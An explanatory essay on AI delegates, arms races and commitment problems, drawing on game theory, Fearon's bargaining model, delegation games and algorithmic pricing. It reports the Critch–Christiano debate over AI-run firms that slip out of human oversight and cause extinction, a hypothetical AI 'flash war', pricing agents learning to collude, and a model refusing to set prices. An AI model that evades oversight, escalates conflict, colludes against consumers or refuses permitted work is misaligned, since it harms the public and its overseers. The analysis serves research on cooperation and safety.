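# Can AI agents get their principals out of arms races and commitment dilemmas?

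## Arms races, commitment problems and what a faithful agent inherits

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons or other means of beating one another because each fears falling behind. All pay for the build-up, and often none ends up ahead. Firms that keep undercutting each other's prices are in much the same position. Economists and political scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

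A person, firm or state (the principal) can now have an AI system (its delegate) trade, negotiate or plan for it in these contests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, reports that groups of agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle. Most work on AI safety studies whether a single system does what its own principal wants. But even a delegate that does this perfectly will meet delegates whose principals want something else, and it takes on its principal's conflicts along with its goals. Could such delegates get their principals out of an arms race, or would they only speed it up?

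### The arming game

Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to arm or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs include everything each state cares about, such as money, safety and lives.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. Arming gets A one point more whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 2 if they had both held back.

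Mutual arming is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both parties would be better off under mutual restraint, so moving there would be a Pareto improvement (a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off), but neither can bring it about alone.

Any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried one out on two colleagues in 1950, and that Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. A social dilemma extends the game to any number of parties. Each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In a low-stakes example from Hammond and colleagues,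 an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each user gains a little from such an assistant, but once everyone has one, nobody can get a table.

### Why a loyal delegate still arms

The restaurant assistant is doing its job well. The quality it shows is usually called intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers only motive, so an intent-aligned delegate can still misjudge a situation or misread its instructions.

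Suppose both states hand the decision to intent-aligned delegates that make no such mistakes, and each delegate maximises its own principal's payoff. A's delegate faces the same payoffs as A did. Arming still earns three rather than two if B doesn't arm, and one rather than zero if B does, so A's delegate arms. B's delegate does the same for the same reason. Greater intelligence does not help, because a player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the other side will do. It only needs to know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

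A would much rather have mutual restraint than mutual arming. A's loyal delegate has this information but can't secure mutual restraint alone, because it chooses only the row of the table and B's delegate chooses the column.

A better objection is that the states might care about each other. If each gave the other's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own, holding back would become the dominant strategy. But the payoffs should already include any such concern, and with that much of it the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma. A delegate that added concern its principal didn't have would no longer be maximising what its principal wants. Replacing the players with faithful delegates therefore changes the outcome only if the delegates can do something their principals could not.

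### Two games that look similar

What that something is depends on the game, and not every arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and arms only out of fear that the other will arm. In chicken, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each number below is an illustrative payoff to one side.

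| Outcome for one side | Arming game | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stag hunt is a problem of assurance. It has two equilibria in which the sides make definite choices, mutual restraint and mutual arming. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, so better information about intentions may be all that the parties need. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) finds it farfetched that two states would fail to solve such a problem by talking. But talking may not be enough, because a side that had decided to arm would still prefer the other to hold back (2 against 1). It would therefore offer assurances too, and the listener would have to tell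 the two kinds of speaker apart.

Chicken is a contest over who yields. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that it differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two worst outcomes. That difference removes the dominant strategy, because each side now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer, but if both throw theirs away, they crash. A commitment race, where each side hurries to bind itself first, carries the same danger.

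The value of being able to bind oneself therefore depends on the game. In the stag hunt, one side can solve the problem by binding itself to hold back, since the other then does best by holding back too. In chicken, a side can bind itself to stand firm and so force the other to back down. In the arming game, a state that binds itself to restraint gets 0, because its rival arms and gets 3.

### Why rational rivals do not simply strike a deal

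The arming game leaves out bargaining, but real rivals can bargain. Fearon's article is the standard treatment of why bargaining can fail. It starts from the puzzle of why rivals fight at all, since war is destructive and both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the fighting would produce.

His example has two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever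 fighting is costly, neither party is risk-seeking, the stake is divisible, and there is some true probability of victory.

Fearon divides explanations of war into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, or they may be rational, bear the losses themselves, and still fight. Fearon sets the first two aside. A competent and loyal agent ought to remove both, since it would reason well and count its principal's losses as its own. It would still inherit the third problem, and Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties may fail to reach a settlement within the bargaining range.

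One is private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even chances if it attacked at once. In the $100 example, a party sure of victory values war at $80 and a party with even chances values it at $30. Together they want $110, so no split of the $100 will satisfy both. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of its own army, but it could not usefully share this. Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A signal such as mobilising troops is easier to believe, because a less determined state would hesitate to send it, but it can also start the war.

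Commitment problems are a different obstacle, and they arise even when both sides know everything. A commitment problem exists when a deal that all parties prefer fails because at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Fearon's main case is preventive war. In a numerical example of his model, two states, A and B, divide a stake worth 1 in every period, each period counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, and war costs each side 1. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger, so from the next period on B would win with probability only 0.2.

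If B attacks now, it expects 6, which is seven-tenths of a stream worth 10, minus the cost of the war. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of the stake in every later period, and B will do no better by fighting than by accepting. Waiting is worth only 1.9 to B even if A concedes everything in the first period, so B attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.7 to B and 0.3 to A, which would give them 7 and 3 instead of the 6 and 2 they get from war. A would willingly promise that split now, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. B need not expect A ever to attack; it fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon thinks preventive motives are common in practice, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive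 war.

Indivisible stakes are the last of the three reasons and the one Fearon finds least convincing. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But rivals can usually pay each other off, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. This seems right, at least for lotteries, because drawing lots divides the prize into chances of winning it, and the remaining problem is that the loser may fight anyway.

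### What makes a promise credible

A commitment, whether a promise or a threat, is credible when others have reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. In the arming game, a bare promise of restraint is not credible. One remedy is an outside enforcer that fines each state more than one point for arming. Holding back would then be the dominant strategy for both, but states seldom face an enforcer with that power.

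The other remedy is to make the promise conditional. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does the same can. In their procedure for artificial agents, each agent proposes an action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, all carry out their proposals; if any refuses, everyone chooses freely. In the arming game, a state that refuses ends up with 1 and a state that commits to mutual restraint gets 2, so Zhu and colleagues can prove that mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. But the proof assumes that the environment holds agents to their commitments, which rival states can't assume.

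Repetition can sometimes replace an enforcer. If the states play the arming game repeatedly, each can threaten to arm forever if the other arms once. Cheating gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so the threat works if there is always at least an even chance of another round. It stops working if a single defection can end the game for good. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, neither man can safely rely on the other's promise, however long their dealings might otherwise continue.

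### Where AI delegates may differ

An AI delegate might be able to do what a human envoy cannot, and four properties matter most.

AI delegates can exchange offers far faster than diplomats, which gives them time to search for deals that people would miss. Hammond and colleagues warn that delegation could also increase the speed and scale at which conflict emerges, which would leave people less time to intervene.

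A rival could in principle inspect an AI delegate's code or written instructions, which it cannot do with a human ambassador's mind. Inspection could reveal private information and would make conditional promises much easier to check. Principals would still have an incentive to misrepresent, though, and could show one set of instructions while running another. Inspection may also reveal that two delegates are near copies of each other. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing its own copy should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Others reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice.

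A program might also bind itself more firmly than a person can, by following a rule that nobody can revoke. In the arming game, that could make a conditional promise of restraint believable. It would also make threats more believable and mistaken commitments impossible to undo.

Capability is the hardest of the four properties to judge. Hammond and colleagues expect that failures between agents with the same goal will mostly fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Where goals differ, they think more capable agents may bring worse outcomes. A more capable delegate is better at finding a deal that both sides prefer, but also at bluffing, spotting loopholes and winning the war if the deal fails. The next nine cases, which range from formal models to experiments and the race to build advanced AI, test what each property does when the principals are still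 in conflict.

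## Two self-driving cars with loyal agents: why alignment with each principal is not enough

Two self-driving cars are each delivering a passenger, and each can take either the autobahn or a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses this example to separate two kinds of failure. A car can serve its passenger badly, or two cars can serve their passengers well and still get in each other's way. To isolate the second kind, suppose each passenger has exactly the same payoffs as their car.

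| | Car 2 takes autobahn | Car 2 takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whether the other car takes it too (3 against 2) or not (6 against 0), so both take it and get 3 each. If only one had taken it, they would have averaged 4.

This differs from the arming game in that the car that goes by the beachfront gets only 2, so neither passenger would volunteer for it. Both would agree to toss a coin for the autobahn, since the toss gives each an expected payoff of 4. But after the toss, the loser's car can still join the autobahn and get 3 instead of 2. As with the lotteries that Fearon discusses, both sides want the deal, but it fails unless something holds the loser to it.

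### Measuring the loss

Sourbut and colleagues call this kind of situation a delegation game. There are as many agents as principals, and only the agents act. Each combination of their actions gives a payoff to every agent and a possibly different payoff to every principal. Welfare is the average payoff, and the principals' loss is the highest welfare they could have had minus the welfare they get. With loyal cars on a crowded autobahn, the loss is 4 − 3 = 1.

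Two measures describe how well an agent serves its own principal. Individual alignment measures how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Payoffs of 60 and 20 express the same preferences as payoffs of 6 and 2, so Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale everyone's payoffs to a standard form before taking the distance between them. Individual capability measures how well the agent does given what the others are doing, from 0 if it gets the worst payoff still open to it to 1 if it gets the best.

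Two more measures describe the agents as a group. Collective alignment is high when each agent's preferences are close to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about overall welfare. Collective capability is the fraction of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible average that the agents close. It is 0 for loyal, competent cars that jam the autobahn and 1 for cars that always manage to split up.

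Even perfectly loyal, competent and cooperative agents may not get the best result for their principals. Suppose the first passenger is on her way to hospital, so each of her payoffs is ten times her car's. Her car is still perfectly aligned with her, because multiplying her payoffs by ten doesn't change her preferences. The cars cooperate by taking different routes, but their combined payoff is the same whichever car gets the autobahn. If the patient's car takes the beachfront, the passengers get 20 and 6, an average of 13. If it takes the autobahn, they get 60 and 2, an average of 31. Even the jam would give them an average of 16.5. The agents lack calibration, which requires their payoffs to be in the same proportion to one another as their principals' payoffs.

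### The bound, with numbers

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues sets an upper limit on the principals' loss:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *IA*<sub>i</sub>) + *r*[(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>best</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from misalignment, which adds up each agent's shortfall from perfect individual alignment (*IA*<sub>i</sub>), weighted by the size of its principal's stakes (*m*<sub>i</sub>). The number of principals is *n*, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences. The expression in square brackets is the welfare that the agents lose by their own standards, and *r* converts it into the principals' units. The agents lose part of this welfare through individual mistakes, which can lower their welfare from the worst equilibrium *w*<sub>0</sub> to *w*<sub>ε</sub>. They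 lose the rest through poor cooperation. *CC* is their collective capability, and *w*<sub>best</sub> is the highest average welfare they could reach. The last term, *R*, is the loss from poor calibration, which is zero if calibration is perfect or if all the agents want the same thing.

For the loyal cars, the limit on the passengers' loss simplifies to (1 − *CC*)(4 − 3), because individual alignment is 1, the cars make no mistakes, and their payoffs equal their passengers', so *r* is 1 and *R* is 0. If the cars cannot cooperate at all, the limit is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose. If collective capability is one half, the passengers can lose at most 0.5.

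The loss here is one point out of four, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that loyal and competent agents can lose almost everything there is to lose. In an arming game, for example, mutual restraint might be worth 100 to each side, mutual arming 1, arming alone 101 and holding back alone 0. Both agents arm, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100, a loss of 99 out of the 101 points between the best and worst payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues also construct games in which the agents' preferences become almost identical and the loss still approaches the maximum. Small mistakes can also compound, so that even in some games where every equilibrium is ideal, agents that fall only slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst result.

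Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and averaged the principals' welfare. Welfare rose with every measure, and in these small games alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit became looser as the games grew. A second experiment tested how well an observer could estimate the measures from samples of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability means comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and an observer may never see the alternatives. The games were random payoff tables with no AI systems involved, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't show which failures are common in practice.

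The theorem is also less informative about cooperation than it looks, because Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability by the welfare that agents reach, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. If two cars have a collective capability of zero, we know that they jammed the autobahn, but not what would have prevented it. Sourbut and colleagues add that in a true prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to do but defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in one in the first place.

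The example makes several simplifications that matter for what follows. Each agent has one principal, and the agents choose only once. Nobody picks a delegate based on how rivals will respond, as principals do in strategic delegation. The principals also hand over control completely, so the cars never consult their passengers. Real principals can be consulted, and a loyal agent would presumably want to consult them before doing anything drastic.

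### Conflict that no principal would endorse

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of three posts from 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider whether asking would be enough in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They focus on unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection. The term covers a war that a principal approved at the time but would have rejected with a clearer head, and excludes a war that a ruler simply wants. They admit that "proper reflection" is vague, and they try to keep to cases where the verdict would be obvious.

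By this definition, the jam on the autobahn may not count as unendorsed conflict, because each passenger, knowing that the other car was going to take the autobahn, would endorse their own car's choice. The jam would be unendorsed only if the cars could have bound themselves to the result of a coin toss but didn't. Unendorsed conflict is therefore narrower than the cooperation failures in a delegation game, because it covers only the cases where better or better-informed agents would have avoided the conflict.

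The last post in the series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), gives two conditions that must both hold for intent-aligned agents to end up in such a conflict. The first is that the agents either lack an ability that cooperation needs, such as making credible promises, or misread their principals. They may misread how bad their principals would consider a particular conflict, or how their principals would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. For example, an agent that learns its principal's wishes by watching the principal negotiate could pick up a stubbornness that the principal would reject.

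Consultation must then fail to catch the error. The AI's advice may have distorted the principal's judgement, without any intent to deceive, so that the principal approves a decision they would once have rejected. A catastrophe may have left the principal unable to intervene. Or the damage may come from an earlier choice that nobody recognised as important, such as building a system in a way that prevents it from making credible commitments later.

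### Why capable agents might not make peace in time

Advanced AI systems might have remedies that human rivals lack. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that an AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, or that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Sometimes it is enough that the parties can verifiably disclose their strength. The strongest party has reason to prove its strength, so others take a failure to disclose as a sign of weakness. The next strongest then has reason to disclose too, and so on.

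This can break down when proving strength would also reveal a secret the other side could exploit. Japan in 1904 could not explain how it meant to beat Russia without spoiling the plan. The remedy is conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals its strength and its secret weapon only if the other has bound itself not to exploit the secret. The two then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives sufficient conditions under which agents that already have devices for making such commitments can reach efficient outcomes without a third party.

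Clifton gives three reasons why these abilities might not exist in time. First, building a more transparent successor may be slow and expensive, and an AI that stops to do it could fall fatally behind a rival that doesn't. Second, AI systems may be able to start a devastating war well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. In that period they might be little better than humans at solving problems of trust. Third, some information may be impossible to disclose. If the only way to learn how hard a complex system would fight is to run simulations that need a lot of computing power, no short proof can show it. The first two problems might last only for a brief transition, but a war could still happen during it.

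In a commitment race, two agents may bind themselves to incompatible demands, and making their commitments credible does not remove that danger either. Agents can reduce it with fallback rules, such as committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first-round commitments clash. But Clifton warns that if agents become only somewhat better at binding themselves, they may make more threats and carry out more of them.

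### The case for leaving cooperation to aligned assistants

A loyal and capable adviser ought to foresee most of these failures. It would warn its principal that a hair-trigger threat might start a war, look for a deal that both sides prefer, and propose it to the other side's adviser, which would also have been looking for one. If the adviser lacked some technique for cooperation, it could research it. On this view, people who worry about conflict between AI systems should work on alignment and leave most of the remaining work to the aligned systems.

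The fullest debate over this view concerned a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021). In the main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so regulators have trouble showing any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. In one variation, engineers are automated before managers, and in another, banks adapt, but the ending is the same. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives the process regardless of which company takes each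 step, and that fixing one AI system at a time may not be enough to stop it.

Christiano replied that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. A firm loyal to its shareholders would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, but it would use the proceeds for the shareholders' benefit, which includes keeping them alive. He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not simply tell the board where things were heading.

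Critch answered that the board would already have told the automated executive not to check in. In his account, the executive at first checks in regularly, but this slows the company down, so the board ends the practice, even after the executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. Christiano thought that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while moving steadily away from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. But he agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

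Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much groups that care for people lose in a competitive economy. Christiano thought they lose very little. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and one group saves only 95 per cent, that group's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch feared that groups devoted purely to gaining power would coordinate more easily with one another, since their goals are simple and alike, and that everyone else would end up copying them. Christiano asked for a concrete example and doubted there was one. An American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors to raise total output would lose out to one that sold them.

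Two others in the exchange added arguments for Christiano's side. Carl Shulman argued that only a few governments matter, and that they are strong enough to regulate their companies and force a slowdown. If honest AI advisers told those governments' leaders that the present course would kill them, the leaders would have strong reason to act, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Vanessa Kosoy thought it plausible that research on cooperation would reduce to research on alignment, because people could ask an aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one. The AI would also have a reason to change itself if it saw some chance that its rivals would do the same.

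### What each side has to assume

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. If it covers only motive, as in Christiano's own definition, then an executive that warns its board, is overruled and obeys seems aligned enough. The boards are then playing the arming game, with speed in place of weapons. Critch has the stronger argument here, because loyal agents could well speed up a loss of oversight that every board regrets. But for his story to end in extinction, the executives must also go on destroying what their shareholders need to live, and neither the shareholders nor their governments must be able to stop them. It is hard to see how agents that were still trying to help their principals would do that.

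Shulman's argument depends heavily on what the advisers would report. In the arming game from the previous section, if the advisers show that arming ruins any state that does it, whether or not the other state arms too, neither has a reason to arm and the race ends. But if they show that only mutual arming is ruinous, with a payoff of −10 for each side, each state still wants to arm if the other doesn't. The game then becomes chicken, with each side trying to make the other yield.

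The advisers might also report a risk instead of a certainty. Suppose arming brings a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10 to the state that arms. Arming alone is then worth 2.35 on average instead of 3, which still beats the 2 from mutual restraint. Mutual arming is worth 0.45 instead of 1, which still beats the 0 from holding back alone. So both states arm, even though their advice is accurate. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought it unlikely.

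Good advice therefore helps most when the problem is ignorance or mistrust, as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, advisers can propose a treaty with inspections and penalties, but it works only if inspection is feasible and the penalties are large enough to deter cheating.

The plan to leave cooperation research to AI assistants also requires the assistants to be aligned and good at this research before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. A version of Critch's "flash war" from the exchange shows how that could go wrong. Two countries hand military decisions to systems that mean well but bargain poorly. The systems recommend automatic retaliation, persuade their principals in good faith, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman objected that an AI powerful enough to receive such authority should be able to forecast the danger. That may be so, but leaders could also assume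 that a system that succeeds at other tasks must be good at this one.

Clifton and colleagues accept much of the case for delegating the research. They would postpone questions that assistants could answer later and focus on what must be in place before then, such as a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments an AI's overseers should encourage and which they should forbid. Christiano's own argument for early work on alignment also supports this early preparation. He held that a research field is hard to build quickly and that fast AI progress might leave no time to catch up, and neither concern is specific to alignment.

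## Firms that delegate output and prices

Unlike the passengers and boards in the previous section, business owners often consider how their choice of agent will affect the other side. An owner who cares only about profit might hire a manager eager for market share, because a competitor that knows this may produce less. Choosing a delegate whose goals differ from one's own to influence how rivals respond is called strategic delegation.

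John Vickers (1985) studied owners who reward managers for output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, let competing owners choose their managers' incentives. They found that when firms compete over quantities, each owner pays the manager more for an extra unit than the firm earns on it.

### Hiring a manager who overproduces

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The profit on each unit, its price minus its cost, is 12 minus the firms' total output. If both make 4 units, they earn 4 on every unit, or 16 each. Neither gains by changing its output alone, because a firm whose rival makes 4 units earns *q*(8 − *q*) from making *q* units, and this is highest at *q* = 4.

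A firm maximises its profit by making half the difference between 12 and its rival's output, so it makes less when it expects its rival to make more. If the first firm could convince the second that it was going to make 6 units, the second would make only 3. Each unit would then earn 3, giving the first firm 18 and the second 9. But an announcement alone would not convince the second firm, because if the second made 3 units, the first would rather make 4.5 than 6.

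A manager's contract can make the announcement believable. Suppose the first owner rewards a manager for profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The manager then acts as if each unit cost 3 less, and does best by making half of 15 minus the rival's output. That comes to 6 when the rival makes 3, and 3 is the rival's best response to 6. (The owner can lower the manager's base salary to offset the bonus, so these figures leave pay out.)

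The second owner can do the same. If the bonuses per unit are *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, the first manager makes (12 + 2*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)/3 units, and the first owner's best bonus is 3 − *b*<sub>2</sub>/4. When both owners choose their best bonus, each pays 2.4 per unit. Each manager makes 4.8 units, the profit per unit falls to 2.4, and each owner earns 11.52. The table shows the owners' profits if they first decide whether to hire such a manager and then set the best bonus.

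| | Owner 2 hires no manager | Owner 2 hires an aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 hires no manager** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Owner 1 hires an aggressive manager** | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Hiring the manager raises an owner's profit from 16 to 18 if the other owner doesn't hire one, and from 9 to 11.52 if the other does. Both owners therefore hire managers and earn 11.52 each, when they would have earned 16 each if neither had. The choice of delegate is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each manager follows the contract faithfully and each owner chose it sensibly. The owners lose, but customers get 9.6 units instead of 8, at a price 1.6 lower.

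### Why the result reverses when firms set prices

Firms may instead set prices and sell differentiated goods, which are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges a little more loses only some of its customers. When one firm raises its price, the other can profitably raise its own. An owner therefore wants a manager who is less aggressive than a profit-maximiser. Fershtman and Judd found that owners in such a market pay managers less for an extra unit than the firm earns on it.

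For example, suppose each firm sells 20 units minus its own price plus two-thirds of its rival's price, with prices measured above cost. Without delegation, both charge 15 and earn 225. If each owner can set the manager's incentives, both do best by charging the manager 4 for every unit sold, as if each unit cost 4 more to make. The managers then set a price of 18, and each owner earns 252. An owner who does this alone earns about 229, still more than 225, although the rival gains more.

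Delegation now moves the owners closer to the 300 each that they could earn by jointly charging 30. This gets them partway out of their dilemma, but customers pay higher prices.

### What a rival has to see and believe

The result in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* depends on each firm's managers knowing the other managers' incentives. In the duopoly, for example, suppose the second firm has cut its output to 3 because it believes the first firm's manager will make 6. The first owner could then secretly tell the manager to ignore the bonus and maximise profit. The manager would make 4.5 units, and the owner would earn 20.25 instead of 18.

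A rival that foresees this won't cut back. If contracts are secret, or owners can secretly change them after showing them, each firm expects the other's manager to maximise profit, and both firms return to making 4 units. The same happens with prices. When both managers charge 18, an owner who secretly has their manager charge 16 earns 256 instead of 252. Neither firm can therefore trust the other's high-price contract, and prices fall back to 15.

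Secrecy therefore lets the owners avoid their dilemma when they compete over quantities, but keeps them in it when they compete over prices. Customers are worse off with secrecy in the first case and better off in the second. Transparency between delegates can thus hurt the principals, and when it helps them, it may hurt others.

An AI agent's prompt usually fails both conditions, because rivals can't see it and its owner can rewrite it in seconds. Publishing the prompt could also bring legal trouble. One law firm advises companies not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat disclosure as a way of communicating with competitors. Even a rival that read the prompt would find it hard to predict how the model would respond to the wording, as the experiments below show.

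A platform that runs agents for many users could do better by publishing the rule its agents follow and committing to it. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, studies users' incentives under this assumption, and the results suggest that a fixed, public rule is still not enough. In one example, an item is worth 100 to a user whose best bid is 50, but the user's agent may not bid more than 40 per cent of the value the user reports. The user therefore reports a value of 125, so that the agent can bid 50. Rivals who had read the rule would still not know the bid, because the user's instructions would be private. Dube also imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers and found that users of every model could gain by exaggerating.

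For strategic delegation to work, then, rivals would need to see the user's instructions as well as the agent's rule, and the platform would have to stop the user from changing either until the rivals had responded. Bruno Salcedo (2015) concluded that pricing algorithms will inevitably end up colluding under conditions like these, in which each can periodically read the others' code while that code stays fixed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, consider the practical relevance of Salcedo's assumptions controversial, and their own experiments produced high prices without them.

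### How learning algorithms avoid a price war

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error. For each recent history of prices, the program keeps an estimate of the profit that each price it could set would bring from then on. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. It then revises the estimate for the price it chose:

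new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the next period)

Here *α* sets how quickly the program learns and *δ* how much it values the next period's profit.

In the main experiment, two such programs set prices for firms with identical costs and differentiated goods. They started with no knowledge of the market, weren't told to collude, and couldn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled down. Prices typically ended up well above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but was still substantial with three or four.

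The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old price. In the market with prices of 15 and 30, each firm earns 300 if both charge 30. A firm that cuts its price to 20 earns 400 that period. But if its rival then charges 15 for two periods, the firm's best response is to charge 15 too and earn 225 each period, so it gains 100 and then loses 150. This is enough to deter the cut if each period counts at least 0.76 times as much as the one before. The threat is credible because 15 is also the rival's best price against 15. The punishment is temporary, unlike the permanent retaliation in the repeated arming game, so a single mistake doesn't end cooperation for good.

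Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had found that Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory, and so couldn't punish rivals, than when they had one. Programs without memory have presumably failed to learn the most profitable strategy, and a firm that noticed would replace them.

The main weakness of the 2020 experiment as evidence about real markets was that its programs learned slowly. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices started to rise much earlier. A firm would lose money on real sales while its program experimented.

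### Language models as pricing agents

Language models don't need this training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in nearly the same market. They used GPT-4, because it was the only one of five models that found the profit-maximising price in every test without a competitor. (Two of the three tests of Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused to set prices.)

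Each run had two agents and lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent saw its costs, the notes it had written to itself in the previous round, and up to 100 rounds of data on past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them their competitor was a machine.

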